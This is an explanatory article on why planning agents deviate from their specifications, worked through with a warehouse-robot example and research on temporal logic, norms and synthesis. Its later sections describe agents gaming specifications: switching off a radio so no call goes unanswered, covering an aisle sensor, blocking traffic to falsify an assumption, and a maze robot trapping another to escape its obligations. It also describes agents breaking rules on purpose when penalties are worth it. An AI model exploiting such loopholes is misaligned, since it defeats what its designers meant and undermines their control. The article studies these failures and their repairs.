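# Why autonomous planning agents deviate from their specifications: deliberation, plan failure and deliberate violation

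## Planning agents, their specifications and three sources of deviation

A planning agent chooses its own sequence of actions, based on a goal and a model of what its actions do. Its designer writes a specification, which states what the agent must achieve and avoid, often with deadlines and a required order for the steps, and leaves the agent to work out how to meet it. This is useful where tasks and surroundings vary too much for anyone to program every case in advance, but it means the designer may not know exactly what the agent will do until it acts.

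A deviation is behaviour that surprises the designer, whether it breaks the specification or complies with it. Deviations have three main causes. In correct deliberation, the agent reasons soundly to a plan that nobody foresaw, and this often breaks no rule. In plan failure, the agent's actions do not have the effects its model predicted. In deliberate violation, the agent breaks a rule on purpose because it benefits from doing so.

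### A robot with two parcels

A small delivery problem can produce all three sources of deviation. At minute 0, a warehouse robot is at a depot with two parcels. It must deliver one to dock A by minute 10 and the other to dock B by minute 12. It shares one aisle with other traffic and must not enter while the aisle is occupied. The aisle is occupied from minute 0 to minute 5 and free after that. Unloading takes no time, and the robot may wait anywhere.

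| Route | Minutes | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to dock A, direct | 4 | Through the shared aisle |
| Depot to dock A, detour | 7 | Avoids the aisle |
| Dock A to dock B | 4 | |
| Depot to dock B | 3 | |
| Dock B to dock A | 6 | One-way route through a door |

Only the direct route from the depot to dock A uses the aisle. A minute counts as 5 units, so we can compare the penalty for a delay with the penalty for breaking a rule. The robot plans with the same figures.

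### How the agent gets from a goal to an action

In *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso describe planning as prediction combined with search. The agent uses its model to predict what would happen if it took an action, and searches among the alternatives for an organised set of actions that leads to the goal.

STRIPS, a formalism that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, is a standard way to write down such a model. A STRIPS problem has an initial state, a goal state and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For "drive from the depot to dock A by the detour", the precondition is that the robot is at the depot, and the postcondition is that it is at dock A and no longer at the depot. A simple planner picks an action whose preconditions hold in the initial state, computes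 the state that would follow, and repeats from there. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries a different action. Any sequence that reaches the goal counts as a solution. Unless somebody adds a criterion, such as least total time, nothing makes the planner choose the solution a person would have picked.

The robot's problem needs more than this, because its actions take time and it has two goals and a rule to follow. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) extends STRIPS with actions that have a duration, norms, and a set of goals that may be inconsistent with one another.

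Ghallab and his co-authors separate planning from acting because planning searches over predicted states, while acting continually assesses and adapts to the state the agent observes. On a manufacturing line, where the environment is predictable and well modelled, an agent can finish planning before it acts. In open settings, where outside events are hard to model, Ghallab and his co-authors expect plans to fail and treat replanning as a normal part of the design.

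Many agents do little or no search of this kind. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention, the agent selects from a library of plans that a programmer wrote beforehand. Each plan has three parts: a trigger, a condition on the agent's current beliefs, and a body of steps. A BDI robot might have two plans for the trigger "deliver to dock A": a direct route, which applies if the robot believes the aisle is free, and a detour, which always applies. When the trigger occurs, the agent collects the plans whose conditions hold, chooses one and commits to it. The chosen plan is then an intention, and the agent works through its steps, possibly alternating them with the steps of other intentions. If a step is itself a goal, the agent returns to the library for a way to achieve it.

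The basic BDI cycle takes little computation, and people wrote every step in it. It has no general mechanism for looking ahead, so the agent can start on a library entry whose later steps make another goal impossible. Some BDI systems therefore call a planner when no entry in the library applies, and these systems can again produce plans that nobody wrote. With or without a planner, the agent depends on its model of the world. White (2017) observes that BDI agents typically use deterministic models, in which each action has exactly one outcome, because probabilistic planning is typically intractable in realistically complex environments. External changes can then threaten the agent's intended activities.

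### Plans and policies

A plan is one fixed sequence of actions, whereas a policy gives an action for every situation that may arise. "Take the detour to dock A, then drive to dock B" is a plan. A policy for the same robot would also give an action for when it is back at the depot with one parcel left, even if that never happens in any run.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) relates plans to policies by what the agent can observe. In its most general form, a policy maps everything the agent has observed so far to an action. If the agent can see the full state of the world, and the value of a run is a sum over its stages (or separates over time in a similar way), then the current state and stage are enough to choose the best action. If the agent can observe nothing, the policy depends only on how many steps have passed, so it is a "straight-line plan", a fixed sequence of actions.

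*Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) gives a loop for executing a policy over states. The agent repeatedly observes the current state and performs the action the policy assigns to it, stopping when it reaches a state for which the policy has no action. In the harbour example, the action "park" is nondeterministic. It can leave an item in either of two parking areas, or in transit if neither has space, and the agent cannot choose among these outcomes. A fixed sequence that continues with "deliver from the first parking area" works for only one of the three. *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Models* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) therefore no longer treats plans as sequences of actions once actions can lead to a set of states.

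A policy over states cannot express some instructions. Nau's example is to try a door twice and go to another door if it stays shut. The world is in the same state after the first failed attempt as after the second, with the door closed, yet the agent should try again after the first and go to another door after the second. A policy over histories can express this instruction because the second history contains one more failed attempt.

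### Specifications in temporal logic

"The parcel is at dock A" describes a single state, whereas deadlines, orders and prohibitions concern a whole run. A trace records one run as a sequence of states and actions, and a temporal logic is a formal language for statements about traces. Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, is the version that suits agents whose tasks end. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) sets out and analyses it. According to *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026), AI researchers use LTLf widely, including in planning.

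LTLf starts from propositions, each true or false at every instant of the trace. For the robot, one instant can stand for one minute. Propositions can be combined with the usual signs ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then"). LTLf also has two operators for time. The formula ○φ holds if φ holds at the next instant. The formula φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", holds at instant i if ψ holds at some instant j between i and the end of the trace, inclusive, and φ holds at every instant from i up to but not including j. Two abbreviations are especially common in practice. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, stands for true U φ. "Always φ", written □φ, stands for ¬◇¬φ, which means that φ holds at every instant from now to the end of the trace.

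Here are three formulas for the robot, with their readings in English:

- ◇parcelA: "Eventually, the first parcel is at dock A."
- □(occupied → ¬enter): "Always, if the aisle is occupied, the robot does not enter it."
- ¬enter U free: "The robot does not enter the aisle until the aisle is free."

The deadline needs a further proposition, by10, which is true from minute 0 to minute 10. The goal is then ◇(parcelA ∧ by10).

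The "always" formula and the "until" formula permit the same runs on the robot's timetable, but they can differ if the timetable changes. If the aisle fills up again at minute 8, the "always" formula forbids entry from then on, while the "until" formula was already satisfied at minute 5 and forbids nothing more. If the aisle never clears, a robot that stays out satisfies the "always" formula, but the "until" formula is false whatever the robot does, because it requires the aisle to become free at some point.

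De Giacomo and Vardi point out another trap for people who learned temporal logic on infinite traces. On an infinite trace, □◇φ means that φ keeps recurring forever, but on a finite trace it is equivalent to φ holding at the last instant. A designer who writes □◇charging to make a robot return to its charger repeatedly has required only that it be charging at the last instant. Putting a condition between the two operators makes the formula useful on finite traces. For example, □(requested → ◇served) requires that whenever there is a request, service comes at that instant or later.

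A formula can also drive an agent directly. Fisher's *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework* describes a system that keeps each outstanding goal as an "eventually" formula on a list. At each step, the program makes as many of these formulas true as it can, starting from the head of the list, which by default holds the oldest. The agent deliberates by reordering the list. If the robot's two deliveries are on the list, changing their order can change whether it sets off for dock A or dock B.

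The agent's model can be written in the same language as its goal. De Giacomo and Vardi translate a whole STRIPS problem into LTLf. Their formulas require that an action occurs only if its preconditions hold, that its effects hold afterwards, that exactly one action occurs at each step, and that everything the action does not list as changed stays the same. A plan exists exactly when some trace satisfies these formulas together with the initial state and ◇goal. The requirement that everything else stays the same is an environment assumption, something that the specification or the agent's model takes for granted about how the world and other agents behave. In the robot's case, it means that an open door is assumed to stay open unless the robot closes it.

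Even short LTLf formulas can be hard to reason about. Deciding whether any trace satisfies an LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. When the environment also makes moves, the agent needs a strategy, a function from the environment's moves so far to the agent's next move. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* notes that finding a strategy that guarantees the formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows as an exponential of an exponential of the formula's length. The two-parcel example is far from these worst cases, but a designer may understand every line of a specification and still have no practical way to list the behaviours that satisfy it.

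### Norms

The aisle rule is also a norm, meaning an obligation or prohibition in a shared system that an agent can break unless the system makes this impossible. The robot is physically able to enter the aisle at minute 1. The warehouse could install a gate to prevent this (regimentation), or leave the aisle open, detect violations and penalize them (enforcement).

How the planner treats a rule matters as much as how the rule is worded. Some norm-aware planners treat norms as unbreakable. *Argumentation based Reasoning about Plans Maintenance Goals and Norms* explains that such a planner produces no plan if it cannot resolve a conflict between norms. The paper instead lets the agent take actions that may cause a conflict, so that different ways of resolving it yield different plans. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) writes norms as temporal-logic formulas that the agent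 intends to make true. If the agent cannot obey all of them, it obeys as many of the important ones as possible at the lowest violation cost. Two robots can therefore have the same formula, □(occupied → ¬enter), but one will never knowingly enter an occupied aisle while the other will under some circumstances.

### Four descriptions that can disagree

Deviations are easier to understand if we distinguish the designer's intention, the written specification, the agent's model and an observer's expectation. In a well-behaved system, these four agree closely enough that nobody needs to tell them apart.

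The designer probably meant that the robot should not endanger or obstruct anyone in the aisle. The written rule only forbids the robot to enter while the aisle is occupied, so it does not cover a person who steps in after the robot. The robot's model contains the times when the aisle is occupied, the length of each route and a door that opens. A supervisor who has read the two deadlines may well expect the robot to serve dock A first because its deadline is earlier, but the specification does not require this.

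A robot that deliberates correctly can still surprise people, because its plan can satisfy the written specification without matching what the supervisor expected or what the designer meant. This can happen even when its model is accurate in every detail. In such a case, a supervisor who sees the robot leave for dock B and reports a fault has mispredicted the robot, and may also have found a preference that the designer never wrote down.

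Plan failure occurs when the agent's model does not match the world. The robot reaches the door on the way from dock B to dock A and finds it locked. Its reasoning was valid, but its model assumed that the door would open. If the parcel for dock A is late as a result, the robot has broken the specification, even though it chose a plan that it predicted would comply.

An agent can deliberately violate its specification even when its model is accurate. The robot correctly predicts that the aisle will be occupied and that entering will break the rule. It compares the penalty with the minutes it would save, chooses a plan that includes the violation, and enters.

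A trace does not always show which of these happened. If it records the robot entering the aisle at minute 3, the robot may have known that the aisle was occupied, or its model may have listed the aisle as free. One cause can also follow another within a single run. Some agents revise their goals and plans during execution when outcomes are unexpected, and Pardo and Straßer warn in *The Goal after Tomorrow* that even partly carrying out a revised plan may lead to foreseeable norm violations.

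## How correct deliberation under temporal constraints produces unexpected plans

The warehouse robot leaves for dock B first, although the parcel for dock A is due two minutes earlier. A planner can derive this choice mechanically from the deadlines, the aisle rule and the travel times.

### From a formula to a plan

An ordinary planner looks for a state in which its goal holds. A temporal goal concerns the whole trace, so the planner must also keep track of earlier events that affect whether the goal is met. It can do so with a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads a trace one instant at a time and changes state according to what it reads. The automaton accepts a trace if it finishes in a state designated as accepting.

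*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) describes the standard planning procedure for actions whose outcomes are certain. The planner builds one automaton for the goal and another for the action model, combines them, and searches for a path to an accepting state. The actions along that path are the plan.

The robot's specification is ◇(parcelA ∧ by10) ∧ ◇(parcelB ∧ by12) ∧ □(occupied → ¬enter), where by12 is true up to minute 12. An automaton for this formula needs five states. Four record which parcels have arrived on time: neither, A only, B only or both. Only the "both" state is accepting. If the robot enters the occupied aisle, the automaton moves permanently to the fifth state.

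In the combined machine, a state consists of the robot's position, the parcels it carries, the minute and the automaton's state. The robot starts at the depot at minute 0, with the automaton in "neither". If it drives to dock B, it arrives at minute 3 and the automaton moves to "B only". If it then drives to dock A, it arrives at minute 9 and the automaton moves to "both", so the planner has found a plan. If the robot waits for the aisle instead, it reaches dock A at minute 9 and the automaton moves to "A only". It then reaches dock B at minute 13, when by12 is false, so the automaton stays in "A only" and no later action can change its state.

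As in STRIPS planning, any solution is acceptable, so a planner that stops at the first accepting path may return a different plan from one that searches for the fastest.

Many planners accept only ordinary goals, so some methods write the automaton into the action model. *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals* (2020) adds an extra action, trans, which alternates with the agent's real actions and updates the automaton's state. If the automaton was in state q and certain facts now hold, trans puts it in state q′ and no other. The goal becomes an ordinary one, to reach an accepting state. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) lists several other methods of this kind, some of which also insert update steps between the real actions. These update steps appear in the planner's raw output but correspond to nothing the agent does.

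### Where the cost explodes

Combining the automaton with the action model multiplies their sizes, and the automaton can be far larger than the formula. How much larger depends on whether the agent can predict the outcomes of its actions.

If outcomes are certain, a nondeterministic automaton is enough. It may have several possible moves for the same input, and it accepts a trace if at least one series of moves ends in an accepting state. Its size can be exponential in the length of the formula, but De Giacomo and colleagues note that planning for an LTLf goal is still PSPACE-complete, as it is for an ordinary goal.

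If outcomes are uncertain, the planner needs a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one move for each input. The agent has to act before it knows which outcome will occur, and a guessed move might suit one outcome but not another. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For scale, 2 to the power 10 is 1,024, while 2 to the power 1,024 has 309 digits. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) proves that doubly exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case for a related family of temporal goals.

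De Giacomo and colleagues avoid part of this work by writing goals about the past. Their logic uses the operators "yesterday" and "since" instead of "next" and "until", with "once" and "historically" as abbreviations. The robot's goal is then that parcel A was once at its dock by minute 10, parcel B was once at its dock by minute 12, and the robot has not entered an occupied aisle at any time so far. The planner can evaluate this goal on the trace so far, without considering how the trace might continue. At each point in the search, it only has to store whether a few key subformulas hold.

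The translation into ordinary planning is polynomial, and the deterministic automaton is at most singly exponential in size. Writing the goal in LTLf and then converting it loses this advantage, because the best known conversions can take triply exponential time. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore recommend the past-time logic for properties that people naturally state about the past, such as having paid the fare before boarding a bus.

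Planners handle many practical problems well below these worst cases, often with heuristics that steer the search towards promising states.

### How one constraint can reverse the robot's plan

The robot has three plans worth considering that keep to the aisle rule.

| Plan | Arrives at A (due by 10) | Arrives at B (due by 12) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the aisle, then A, then B | 9 | 13 | B is a minute late |
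| Detour to A, then B | 7 | 11 | Complies, finishes at 11 |
| B first, then A | 9 | 3 | Complies, finishes at 9 |

A supervisor who expects the robot to go to dock A first is applying the sensible rule of doing whatever is due first. If one worker does jobs of fixed length one at a time, and all the jobs are available from the start, this rule meets every deadline whenever any order can. But the lengths of the robot's jobs depend on their order. Delivering to dock B takes 3 minutes from the depot but 4 from dock A, and delivering to dock A takes 7 minutes by the detour but 6 from dock B. Starting with dock B therefore saves a minute on each delivery.

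Moving the deadline at dock A from minute 10 to minute 9 would not change the plan, because the robot could still start with dock B and reach dock A at minute 9. If the deadline moves to minute 8, the robot has to take the detour to dock A first and go to dock B afterwards. This two-minute change reverses the order of the deliveries, and the robot drives none of the roads it would have driven before.

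Other small changes have the same effect. If the route from dock B to dock A takes 8 minutes, the robot would reach dock A at minute 11, so it again has to start with the detour. Some changes look just as important but have no effect. Moving dock B's deadline from minute 12 to minute 10 rules out the detour plan, but the robot was not going to use that plan.

Deadlines cause the sudden reversals. When a route slows by a few minutes, arrival times shift by the same amount, but a plan that would have met its deadline by one minute now violates the specification. The planner then has to switch to the next best plan, which may have nothing in common with the first.

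Deadlines also make the robot's first decision depend on its last journey. The waiting plan delivers parcel A on time and fails only at minute 13, but the robot must reject it at the depot. An ordering requirement can also constrain the whole plan. If the designer adds ¬parcelB U parcelA, so that parcel B may not arrive until parcel A has, the robot must take the detour and finish two minutes later. If the designer wanted that order all along, the fault was in the original specification, which omitted it, and not in the robot's reasoning.

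In a multi-agent plan, one agent's deadline can determine another's route. Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO*, plan for teams of drones in which some locate emergencies and others carry out rescues. Once the team has sensed an emergency, a locator must assign a rescuer to it within a fixed time. A solver chooses all the drones' movements for the whole mission at once, so someone watching one drone may see no reason for its path.

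The length of the mission also affects whether a requirement can be met. In the formal language that Paul and colleagues use, a requirement to do something within b steps counts as failed if fewer than b steps of the mission remain, even if the drones do it immediately. Planning for one more step can therefore make an impossible requirement achievable.

### Interleaving several intentions

An agent with several intentions can interleave their steps, and the number of possible orders grows quickly. Two intentions of five steps each allow 252 orders, and three allow 756,756.

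Some of these interleavings fail because a step of one intention disrupts another. Yao, de Silva and Logan's *Reasoning about the Executability of Goal-Plan Trees* represents the agent's options as a tree, with the goal at the root, the plans that can achieve it below, and each plan's actions and subgoals below that plan. Besides preconditions and postconditions, actions have in-conditions, which must hold throughout the action. If another intention makes an in-condition false, the action aborts.

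Yao and colleagues derive the conditions of plans and goals from the actions that make them up. They distinguish necessary conditions, which apply to every way of achieving a goal, from contingent ones, which apply only to some. A scheduler can use this information to determine whether two intentions are bound to conflict or will conflict only if the agent chooses particular plans.

For example, suppose the robot also has to measure the temperature behind the door between dock B and dock A. The door must stay shut during the measurement, and driving through it would ruin the result. Yao and colleagues describe earlier work by Thangarajah and others in which the agent suspends a goal that would definitely cause a conflict until that goal is safe to pursue. A robot built this way would stand at dock B with an undelivered parcel and a clear road ahead, and an onlooker could not see why.

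An agent that avoids conflicts can still interleave its plans in many ways, and it needs some basis for choosing among them. In Leask's *GROVE*, the agent combines the possible executions of its plans, discards the combinations it could not carry out, and commits to the one it prefers most. In the main example, a Mars rover on its way to collect several rock samples notices another interesting rock. If its vessel cannot hold them all, the rover has to decide whether the new rock is worth more than one already on its list. It may rationally abandon an intention it has made progress on, so its operators could see it turn away from a sample it had almost reached.

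Considering every possible future may take too much computation, so Leask also proposes a version that samples them. Sampling adds another source of surprise, because two runs from the same situation could draw different samples and lead to different commitments.

### Priorities and dropped goals in N-2APL

When an agent has more to do than time allows, it must decide what to leave undone. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a BDI programming language whose agents schedule their goals and norms together. An N-2APL agent adopts an obligation as a goal with a deadline, and prioritizes it by how important it is to avoid the sanction for missing the deadline. The agent prioritizes prohibitions in the same way, and drops any plan that would violate a prohibition with a higher priority than the plan's goal.

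The programmer gives each plan an expected duration, which the agent treats as fixed. Most plans can run in parallel, but only one "atomic" plan can run at a time. In the paper's example, an agent can have lunch on a train while it reviews a manuscript, but it cannot review two manuscripts at once.

The agent builds its schedule by going through its plans from highest to lowest priority. It inserts each atomic plan in deadline order and keeps it only if that plan and all those already scheduled would still finish on time.

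Suppose an agent has two reviews to write, each needing 4 hours. A review for a major conference is due in 6 hours, and a less important one for a workshop is due in 8. The agent can finish the first at hour 4 and the second at hour 8. Then a family emergency comes up that is more important than both reviews and must be dealt with by hour 3.

If the emergency takes 2 hours, the agent can finish the conference review at hour 6, but it drops the workshop review because it has no time left. If the emergency takes 3 hours, the conference review would finish at hour 7, an hour late, so the agent drops it and finishes the workshop review at hour 7 instead. The extra hour makes the agent drop the more important review and keep the less important one, although it follows its priorities correctly in both cases.

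N-2APL treats every deadline as hard, so the agent does not submit the conference review late. Once the agent can no longer avoid the sanction, it has no reason to continue with the obligation, even though a conference organiser would probably still like to have the review.

Priorities in N-2APL are ordinal, so one higher-priority goal is worth more than any number of lower-priority ones. A robot with one urgent parcel might therefore abandon ten ordinary parcels to deliver it. Alechina and colleagues adopt this ranking to keep deliberation fast. Finding the most valuable set of plans is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. N-2APL's scheduling, by contrast, takes time roughly proportional to the square of the number of plans.

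This speed means that the agent sometimes achieves less than it could. Alechina and colleagues describe three plans of equal priority, where the first is incompatible with the other two, but those two are compatible with each other. If the agent schedules the first plan first, it achieves one goal when it could have achieved two. It still meets their definition of a rational norm-aware agent, because it has dropped nothing of higher priority.

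An N-2APL version of the warehouse robot would probably go to dock A first. If its programmer enters 7 minutes for the delivery to dock A and 4 for dock B, delivering in order of deadline meets both deadlines, and because the durations are fixed, the agent cannot detect that the other order is quicker. Two robots with the same specification could therefore both reason correctly and go to different docks first.

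### Limited thinking time

So far, we have assumed that the robot plans instantly. In practice, the world changes while an agent deliberates, so the agent must also decide when to stop deliberating and act.

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated environment for studying this decision. An agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid that also contains obstacles. Holes and other objects appear and disappear while the agent plans and moves. Pollack and Ringuette used the Tileworld to evaluate a design in which the agent saves deliberation time by screening out most options that conflict with its current plans.

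A year later, in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare degrees of commitment to a plan. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured the share of available points each agent collected.

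Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where cautious agents spent time re-examining plans that were still good. In fast-changing worlds, cautious agents tended to do better if planning took little time, because they noticed sooner when a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. An agent with the right policy for its world can still look foolish in a particular run. A bold agent may head for a hole that is no longer there, and a cautious one may stop repeatedly for no apparent reason.

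The warehouse robot faces the same trade-off. If it goes to dock B first, it has only one minute to spare at dock A. The two journeys take nine minutes. If the robot stops for 15 seconds after each of the first eight minutes of driving to reconsider, it loses two minutes, reaches dock A at minute 11 and misses the deadline. A bold robot would arrive on time, but it would drive all the way to dock A even if someone cancelled the delivery in the meantime.

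An agent may also have to choose which part of its plan to spend its planning time on. *Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments* (Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach, 2003) studies simulated uncrewed aircraft on missions with several phases, such as approach, attack and departure. Each phase needs its own controller, and the planner doesn't have time to produce the best one for every phase, so it has to decide which phase to work on next and how many threats and goals the new controller should cover.

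Computing a perfect allocation of planning time is too hard, so Musliner and colleagues use a greedy method that picks the improvement with the most immediate value. Earlier experiments had shown that this method works better if it discounts later benefits. They then flew three simulated aircraft through the same mission along essentially the same route, each with a different method of allocating planning time, and performance varied widely. Such aircraft may even ignore a goal and survive the phase without earning any reward. An observer could not tell from the flight record alone that the planner had spent its time on a threat in another phase.

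### Showing, explaining and predicting plans

When an agent has reasoned correctly, its designer can help people to understand the plan, or make the planner favour plans that people expect.

The simplest remedy is to have someone review the plan before the agent carries it out. This does not make the plan worse, but it can use up time. Both of the robot's compliant plans have exactly one minute to spare. If a supervisor takes two minutes to approve the plan, the robot can no longer meet both deadlines without breaking the aisle rule. The review has to happen before minute 0 or within the first minute. A policy is harder to review than a plan because it may cover thousands of situations, only a few of which will arise in a run.

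A supervisor who sees the plan may overrule it and insist on dock A first. The robot could still comply by taking the detour, but it would finish at minute 11 instead of minute 9. At 5 units a minute, the more familiar order is 10 units worse.

Explaining the plan may avoid this drawback. The robot could work out the best plan that serves dock A first and report that it takes two minutes longer. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and Kambhampati (2017) attribute the surprise to differences between the agent's model and the person's. Their method searches for facts to add to the person's model so that the agent's plan is the best one in that model too.

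If the robot's supervisor believes that the aisle is free, the robot's plan will look like a mistake, because the supervisor will expect going to dock A first to get both parcels delivered by minute 8. The robot only needs to tell the supervisor that the aisle is occupied until minute 5. Starting with dock B then becomes the fastest compliant plan in the supervisor's model as well. The robot keeps its plan, but somebody has to model the supervisor's beliefs, and if that model is wrong, the explanation will not address what the supervisor has misunderstood.

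The planner can also take the observer into account when it chooses a plan. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly infer the goal from the motion.

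Making a robot's goal clear early can conflict with moving as an observer expects. When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side, an observer who knows which cup is the target expects a direct movement. A wide curve away from the other cup makes the goal clear sooner, but it takes longer and may surprise that observer. A designer therefore has to know who will be watching and what they have been told.

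Later researchers applied these ideas to whole task plans. Fisac, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, look for plans whose remaining actions an observer can predict after seeing the first few. Zhang, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, ask people to label a robot's actions with the tasks those actions seem to serve. They train a model on these labels and use it to favour plans people can make sense of, even if those plans are less efficient.

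For the warehouse robot, a designer could add a penalty for serving the docks in an unexpected order. Starting with dock B saves 10 units, so a penalty above 10 would send the robot to dock A first. This works only if both orders comply with the specification. If dock B's deadline were minute 10, a robot that went to dock A first would reach dock B a minute late, so the designer would have to keep the surprising order and explain it to the supervisor.

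## Plans that satisfy the specification as written but not as meant

Explaining a plan helps when the supervisor would accept it once they understood it, but some plans look worse once explained. Suppose the warehouse robot must also leave no staff call unanswered, and it truthfully reports that it met this requirement by switching off its radio. It has reasoned correctly and broken no rule, but nobody wants this plan. The fault is in the specification, and a planner that searches thoroughly is good at finding such faults.

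### Conditionals that hold because nothing triggers them

"If P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. An agent can therefore make it true either by bringing about Q or by preventing P. Logicians call the second case vacuous satisfaction.

The requirement that every request is eventually served, □(requested → ◇served), has this form. If the robot's model contains an action that switches off the radio, the robot can take that action at minute 0. The proposition "requested" then stays false, so the formula holds at every instant. If the planner minimizes driving time, it will prefer this plan, because a robot that receives no calls does not need to drive.

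The aisle rule, □(occupied → ¬enter), has the same weakness. If a sensor at the entrance determines whether "occupied" is true, a robot that can cover the sensor can make "occupied" false and drive in while people are in the aisle. The designer meant "occupied" to be true whenever people are in the aisle, but the formula doesn't require this.

Adding ◇requested to the specification would rule out the silent radio, but the robot would then fail to meet it on a day when nobody calls. Requiring the radio to stay on is better, but it blocks only one way of avoiding requests. If the robot can also drive out of radio range, the designer has to think of that too.

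### Assumptions that the agent can make false

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a strategy from a temporal specification. The specification usually requires the system to satisfy a guarantee if the environment satisfies an assumption. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach's promise to win a match as long as no player is injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

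The warehouse designer might specify that both parcels will arrive on time if the traffic leaves the aisle by minute 5. If the traffic has to pass the depot to leave, the robot can block the exit by parking across it. The assumption that the traffic leaves by minute 5 is then false, so the robot meets the specification without delivering anything.

Bloem and colleagues give a formal example of a system that runs forever, receiving requests and giving grants. The specification requires a grant one step after each request, but only if the environment keeps sending requests and never repeats one before receiving a grant. If the system never gives a grant, the environment must break one of these assumptions, either by sending a second request or by sending no more. The system therefore satisfies the specification without giving a single grant.

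Standard synthesis treats three of the four possible outcomes as equally good. Bloem and colleagues contrast this ranking with others, two of which appear below. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Holds | Missed | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Broken | Met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
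| Broken | Missed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot that blocks the exit belongs in the bottom row. The standard ranking places it as high as a robot that delivers both parcels, but the cooperative ranking places it last.

The error-resilient ranking addresses a related defect. If an assumption fails through no fault of the system, standard synthesis no longer requires the system to meet its guarantees. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the system could stop serving all of them and still satisfy its specification.

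Some synthesis methods narrow the loophole by requiring the system to keep its guarantees until the environment breaks an assumption. This rules out the system that never gives grants, because it misses a grant before any assumption is broken. But if the guarantee is only that a grant comes eventually, the system has not definitely missed it at any point, so the loophole remains.

In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) obtained a strategy of this kind from an existing tool called slugs. Two robots share a maze with two rows of three cells, and walls force them to change rows through the middle column. The first robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The designer assumes that the second robot keeps returning to the other two corners, so it will always eventually clear the middle.

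The first robot could wait for the second to pass and then go through. In the strategy slugs generates, it instead waits until the second robot has moved to the upper row, then drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the first robot has no further obligations.

Majumdar and colleagues repair this by requiring that, at every point in a run, the environment still has some way to complete its recurring tasks. A designer cannot add this requirement to the specification as a temporal formula about the run, because a trace records only what the second robot did, not what it could still have done. Majumdar and colleagues therefore changed the synthesis algorithm. In the worst case, the new algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of states, as the usual algorithm's does.

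The repair protects only the assumptions the designer wrote down. It would keep the robot from permanently blocking the aisle's exit if the specification includes the assumption that traffic keeps leaving, but not from blocking a fire door that isn't covered by any assumption.

### Requirements that conflict

If the deadline at dock A moves to minute 6, the robot must either miss it or break the aisle rule, because the fastest route that follows the rule takes 7 minutes.

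Kasenberg and Scheutz give a method for this choice in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*. Each norm has a positive weight. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides which norms to suspend. If it suspends a norm, the norm's automaton stays in its current state for that step, and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

The violation cost of a run is the sum of γᵗwₜ over all steps t, where wₜ is the total weight of the norms that the agent suspends at step t. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so suspending a norm later adds less to the sum. The planner combines the automata with a probabilistic model of the agent's actions and searches for a policy with the lowest expected violation cost.

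Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot, with a discount factor of 0.99. They gave a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not interrupting people, 200 to avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 to preventing injury to humans.

In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting has a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701, far less than the damage cost of 200, so the robot waits. In another, it finds broken glass that will injure anyone who enters the room, and the probability that someone enters is 0.125 at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step has a cost of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

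In the last scenario, the robot can now warn the person about the glass, but there is a probability of 0.8 that this will interrupt a phone call. The expected cost of the interruption is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is below 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

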